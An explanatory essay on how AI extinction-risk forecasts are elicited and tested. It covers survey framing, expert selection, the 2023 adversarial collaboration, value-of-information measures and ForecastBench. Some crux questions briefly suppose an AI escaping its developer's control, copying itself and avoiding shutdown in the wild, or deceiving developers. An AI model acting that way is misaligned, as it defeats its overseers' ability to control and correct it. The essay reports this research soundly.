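All these forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, but their answers may not be a better guide to what they would say now, because the question was worded differently. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question was about human extinction, with no cause specified. Hadshar reports that the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, but they had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. Read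 literally, their answers suggest that artificial general intelligence would add little or nothing to the total risk. They may have assumed that the follow-up was about AI, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether they did.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the tournament's extinction questions. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

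The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to give their estimates as "1 in X" by filling in the X.

| Extinction by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

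The same people gave both estimates, 2% and 1 in 30 million. A government that believed the first would treat AI as an emergency, while one that believed the second would give priority to other problems.

One explanation is that asking for percentages leads people to give large numbers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will usually write 1% or 2% rather than a number like 0.000003%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

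But people saw the list of rare events only when they answered in odds, so the examples, rather than the odds format, could have lowered their answers. In a later version, the institute removed the rarest event from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here", so their answers depended on which events the institute had listed.

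Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a way to separate the two explanations. One group would see rare events in percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would see more common events in odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the rare examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the odds format would be.

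That experiment would still not show which format gives more accurate answers. Researchers can test accuracy by asking about rare risks whose frequency they know, as Karger did with Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess at least fourteenfold to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but it does show that examples of rare events do not always push estimates down.

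By September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups are probably less susceptible to its effect than the public, because they are more used to probabilities or have thought about the question before, but they would need to be far less susceptible for the effect to be harmless. Even a hundredfold drop would take the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' current figure. The experts had also seen possible anchors in the tournament's background material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%.

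### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts counted as an expert anyone with a recent paper at a leading venue. That includes people who work on translation or image recognition. It also includes many who have had little contact with AI safety research, as Field found in a smaller survey. Asking only safety researchers would solve that problem but bias the sample toward concern, because people often go into AI safety when they are already worried.

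Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science students put the risk of extinction at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. The average is 4.8%. If half of the worried students go into AI safety, but only one in twenty of the others do, the new safety researchers' estimates will have an average of about 17% and a median of 30% before any of them has learned anything. Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who think AI is harmless may find it easier to take a job building it. AI Impacts found no sign of this when it compared researchers in industry and academia. The median extinction estimate was 5% in both groups.

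The tournament's experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the world's most important problems. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison. People willing to spend months debating the end of the world might be worried about it, whatever their field.

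Two results from the tournament suggest that knowledge of AI explains only part of the gap. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, and knowing how neural networks work would not explain that. The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates was also about as large for nuclear war as for AI. Commenters put the experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, or 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, compared with a ratio of 7.9 for AI. Either specialists tend to overrate the danger they study, or superforecasters tend to underrate the risk of extinction from any cause.

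Grace and colleagues found that the median extinction estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and 5% among those who had thought little. They point out that people who were already worried may have thought more about the subject as a result. Their preprint also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That figure cannot be right if the group's median for the same outcome was 5%, which is the median the preprint gives.

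Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but on very different questions, mostly about political and economic events within two years that were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. Most AI researchers have no forecasting record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups did about equally well on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

There is a little evidence about longer forecasts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades, at least on some subjects. Extinction caused by AI is more like nuclear proliferation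 than border changes because it is partly a technical matter, but proliferation specialists had several past cases to study, and there are none for AI extinction.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they can't soon be proved wrong. That could be true, but someone who sincerely expected the danger to arrive in the 2040s would give the same pattern of answers. The sceptics' long-range forecasts couldn't soon be proved wrong either, so the same bias could have affected them.

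Dividing the question between the two groups would be better than choosing one and ignoring the other. AI researchers are well placed to judge whether developers will detect a deceptive system, while generalists who follow politics may be better at judging whether governments would shut it down in time. Carlsmith's list of premises already separates these judgements, so a survey could ask each group about the premises it knows best and report where the groups disagree.

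### Running a survey, and reading one

Someone who wants to survey experts about AI catastrophe could proceed as follows.

1. Ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, with a deadline and a causal rule for each. Print the exact wording beside every result. Put overlapping questions to the same people.
2. Draw the sample from a list that has nothing to do with people's views on AI risk, such as the authors at a conference. Describe the survey neutrally, and report how many people received it, started it and finished it.
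3. Test the format by randomly dividing the sample into four groups: percentages or odds, each with or without examples of rare events. Report the four results separately. Each group needs a few hundred people, because answers about extinction vary so widely that a smaller test could miss a large effect.
4. Publish every answer without names. If privacy prevents that, give the mean, the median, the quartiles, and the shares of people who answered zero or more than 10%.
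5. Ask for a few sentences of reasons and for probabilities of the main premises. These would reveal whether someone had answered about a different outcome, as may have happened with the tournament's follow-up question.

Readers can check most of the same things in a finished survey. The response rate is especially important because it limits what the results can show about people who did not reply. With a 15% response rate, if 41% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The extremes are implausible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But people in the same country with the same number of citations can still have very different views about AI, and those views may have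 affected who replied.

A journalist with room for only a few sentences could report the AI Impacts result like this:

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 655 AI researchers how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. Half of them said 5% or less. The average was 14.4%, because some gave much higher figures. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. They answered in percentages. In another study, people gave far lower estimates when they saw examples of rare events and then answered in odds.

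## Using near-term questions to test long-term forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 for another 74 years, but people can settle many related questions by 2030. The answers may provide evidence about the danger itself or show whose judgement deserves more trust.

### What a warning event should do to an estimate

A near-term event is evidence for a distant catastrophe if it is more likely in worlds heading for that catastrophe than in other worlds. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. They also give a 30% chance to a warning event before 2030, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control for a month, and would raise their catastrophe forecast to 20% if it happened. These numbers imply that the warning event has a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 27% chance if it isn't.

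The numbers also determine what this person should think if 2030 passes without the event. As with Luis's 30%, today's 10% has to be the weighted average of the two later estimates:

10% = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × x

So x is about 5.7%. Someone who planned to stay at 10% if nothing happened would have an average future estimate of 13%, so their estimate should already be 13%.

People easily overlook this rule. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic who thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that this probably meant the current forecast was too low, and raised it tenfold.

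The rule also limits how likely a confident person can think a large change in their estimate is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any near-term event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

The Forecasting Research Institute has two measures for finding the near-term questions most worth asking. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to a near question to improve their forecast of the distant one. Both measures rely on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

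K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the score a person would expect to lose by reporting q when the right probability is p, if the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The institute uses logarithms to base 10. If U is the distant outcome and c is the near event, then

VOI = P(c) × K(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × K(P(U|not c), P(U))

For the person at 10%, the VOI is 0.3 × 0.0193 + 0.7 × 0.0052, or 0.0094. The institute compares such a figure with the maximum possible VOI, which is that of a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For this person the maximum is 0.141, so the question about the warning event provides 6.7% of it, even though the event would double the person's estimate.

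Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they often regard a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But K is almost nine times larger for the second move, and the first counts for more only when K is divided by its maximum (4.9% against 0.8%).

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Their disagreement, D, is K(a, b) + K(b, a), where a and b are their probabilities for the distant outcome. Then

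VOD = D now − [m × D if c happens + (1 − m) × D if it doesn't]

Here m is a compromise between their two probabilities for c, found by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

In the institute's example, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts doom at 60%. The other puts both AGI and doom at 1%, but agrees that doom would be 60% likely if AGI arrived. Their current disagreement is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the VOD is about 0.5, or 40% of their disagreement.

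That question works well because the two people disagree so strongly about AGI. If two people give the near event the same probability, the VOD can never be positive, meaning the question can't be expected to bring their long-term forecasts closer together. Suppose both give a warning event a 30% chance, and it would raise one person's long-term forecast from 10% to 20% and the other's from 1% to 2%. Their gap is now 9 points. It would grow to 18 points if the event happened and shrink to about 5.1 if it didn't, so the probability-weighted average is still 9.

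### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

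The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the distant outcome. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

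The long-term question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under the institute's million-year definition. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political and public response to AI risk that spring. Excluding one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

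Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could state most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which is that survival requires many things to go right.

Another reader took the concerned side's failure to persuade the superforecasters as strong evidence against its view. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader said, so one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. This is a fair point about how persuasive the argument is, but it is weaker evidence that the argument is false, because the superforecasters earned their records on questions where a long theoretical argument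 was seldom the best guide.

### The best cruxes

The table lists some of the best cruxes, with each group's median forecast and the median share of the maximum VOI that each question would provide.

| By 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Concerned: chance | Sceptics: share of maximum VOI | Concerned: share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
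| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of catastrophe has halved | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are formally at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |

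Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If forecasters you trust become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too, so the choice of question probably isn't simple deference. But the question doesn't specify what they would have seen, so it is of little use to a government looking for warning signs.

Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and another was whether the government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. Even very fast growth is ambiguous evidence. Ten participants said a year of more than 15% world growth by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could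 control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

The METR question would reduce disagreement the most. Counting both of its versions, it was the top crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, their forecasts would move further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%. If it didn't, they would move closer together, to 0.196% and 19.4%. The compromise probability of a finding was 22%, and on the logarithmic measure their disagreement would shrink by 5.35% on average.

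Rosenberg and colleagues report this as 1.2 percentage points, applying the 5.35% to the original gap. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about one point. Either way, the expected agreement comes from the concerned person becoming less worried if nothing alarming happens for several years, which is likelier than a dramatic event convincing the sceptics.

The question about alignment researchers, by contrast, should widen disagreement. In its median pair, the concerned participant's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic's forecast of one in a billion wouldn't change. Since both participants thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, they should expect their disagreement to grow by about 10%.

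The study tested questions one at a time, so it does not show how much several surprises together would change people's estimates. Events before 2030 could therefore settle more than a twentieth of the dispute. The conditional forecasts are also unreliable. The concerned group's median estimate rose to 37% in a ten-minute forecast that assumed two deadly AI incidents of increasing size. When they spent an hour on a similar question, it fell to 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention.

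### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about a longer period. It covered human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 out of 10, whether through AI itself or through people misusing it. The median estimates were:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
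| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures sum to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate questions don't have to add up. On that reading, the groups agree almost exactly on the total and differ only on the timing. Both groups also gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

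The sceptics attributed the delay to the last few tasks that would be hard to automate, slow progress in robotics, and the time businesses take to adopt anything new. Their 7.6% estimate for this century is also about 60 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe, so someone who heard only the lower figure would badly misjudge how much harm they expected AI to do.

The agreement is easy to overrate, though. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two people can give a broad list of outcomes similar total probabilities while expecting different outcomes from it. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%.

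### Conditional trees

The collaboration relied on participants to think of good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some nearer date and would change this probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named another for a later date, and so on. This produced a tree of questions leading from the near future to 2100.

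McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answers would affect their views. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information (VOI) than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

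| Question | Mean share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (platform question) | 0.28% |
| A computer wins the Turing test bet between Kurzweil and Kapor (platform question) | 0.27% |

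The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions out of interest rather than to predict extinction. About 20% of the topics in the interview questions concerned actual harm from AI, compared with 7% on the platforms, where nearly half concerned faster progress. The comparison is still a useful warning that the questions people follow may not help predict extinction. These superforecasters would learn almost nothing about extinction from the result of the Kurzweil and Kapor bet, which has drawn attention for more than twenty years.

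The panel had only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. One person can heavily affect a mean over so few people, so the 6.34% isn't comparable with the medians from the adversarial collaboration. The interviewers also noticed that experts tended to propose dramatic events, which have a low VOI because they probably won't happen. The interviews took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions from each, and perhaps using language models to help.

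### How earlier forecasts have fared

Many near-term forecasts about AI have now come due, and most were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Three of them were about AI benchmarks, and one was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened were:

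| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised both groups, but the experts less so. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same general progress in language models drove all four. Treating them as a single surprise gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, and the right figure is somewhere in between.

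Forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Assuming that all technology advances quickly would therefore have produced good forecasts for AI but poor ones for these climate technologies.

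In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and member of the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

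On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their combined revenue reached $100 billion by July.

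The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd traces some of these errors to overlooking the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. On such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects two more points after the first rise will guess far too low. Todd also admits to having hedged between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress since, but the faster trend continued.

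Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but they correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Whether accuracy carries over to 2100

Forecasters have plenty of feedback on questions that resolve within two years and very little on longer ones. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock's study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 is one of the few to reach 25 years. Rosenberg and colleagues report that experts in the study could still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates over that span on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less.

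That is modestly encouraging about expertise, but it doesn't show that the best forecasters over two years will also be the best over 25. To find out, researchers would have to track the same people's accuracy on both sets of questions.

In the 2022 tournament, the same people made near-term forecasts and estimated existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the near-term questions that had resolved and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest.

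This result shows that the settled questions don't yet favour either side. It leaves open whether near-term accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts, since nobody knows which long-range estimates are right. The settled questions may also be a weak measure of skill, because individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

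Errors about AI capabilities should arguably still affect how much we trust a forecaster on catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration placed most of their risk after 2100 because they expected AI to develop and spread slowly. If progress is much faster than they expected, some of that risk should move into this century. Moving half of the 12% they assigned to the years from 2100 to 2200 would raise their estimate for this century from 7.6% to 13.6%. A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction should also suspect that their other assumptions about slow change are wrong.

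The opposing case is that benchmarks measure what AI can do, while catastrophe also depends on what AI systems try to do and how people respond. The collaboration's results support this. One of its ten-minute questions was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the concerned group, and would have raised their forecast of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12% if it happened. The concerned group's median forecast would have fallen slightly. Both groups' 2023 forecasts imply that AI's success in mathematics should hardly have affected the dispute.

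How much capability forecasting errors matter therefore depends on why a person's estimate was low. Tom, the hypothetical forecaster who thought powerful planning systems were unlikely to exist, should raise his estimate a great deal after the past two years. The errors are also a good argument against any confident claim that AI will stay weak for decades. But Priya, who was nearly sure that such systems would exist and expected developers to align them, has learned little about whether developers will succeed.

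Testing the remaining premises would require questions about control and harm, like the METR question and the best questions from the conditional trees. Most of those questions will not settle before 2030. The tournament's question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists also settles in 2030. Domain experts gave it 9% and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but again only on capabilities.

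### When AI forecasters matched superforecasters

AI has improved at forecasting too. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI models estimate the probabilities of future events, so they can't have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, economics and share prices.

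*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model tested, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. It noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen, who proved much closer, expected one or two. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated that AI would match the very best humans in about six months, but added that people in the field thought this too slow. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

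Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, disputes what that result means. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from July 2024, when individual superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teams that share information might well do better. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI does best where data are plentiful, as with weather and finance, and worse on geopolitical questions where data are sparse. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, criticises researchers behind the parity claims it examined for not ruling out leaked answers or statistical noise.

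These objections affect how large a lead humans might regain under better conditions. They matter less for forecasts of 2100, because even complete parity on ForecastBench would not validate those forecasts. The human baseline dates from 2024, so any question used in the July 2026 comparison had resolved within about two years. An AI model that matches superforecasters on such questions is, at best, as credible as they are on longer-term ones, where their accuracy is unknown.

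On ForecastBench's market questions, the models also receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price once the analysis accounted for the number of attempts, so a forecaster can do respectably by staying close to it. For human extinction, there is no informative market price to copy and little other data.

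AI models have matched superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute cites as some basis for trusting AIRO, its project in which AI models forecast catastrophes. Yet AIRO's models give a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, almost six times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave on a similar question in 2022. Four years of news may explain part of the difference, but we can't tell from the matching scores which estimate is closer to the truth.
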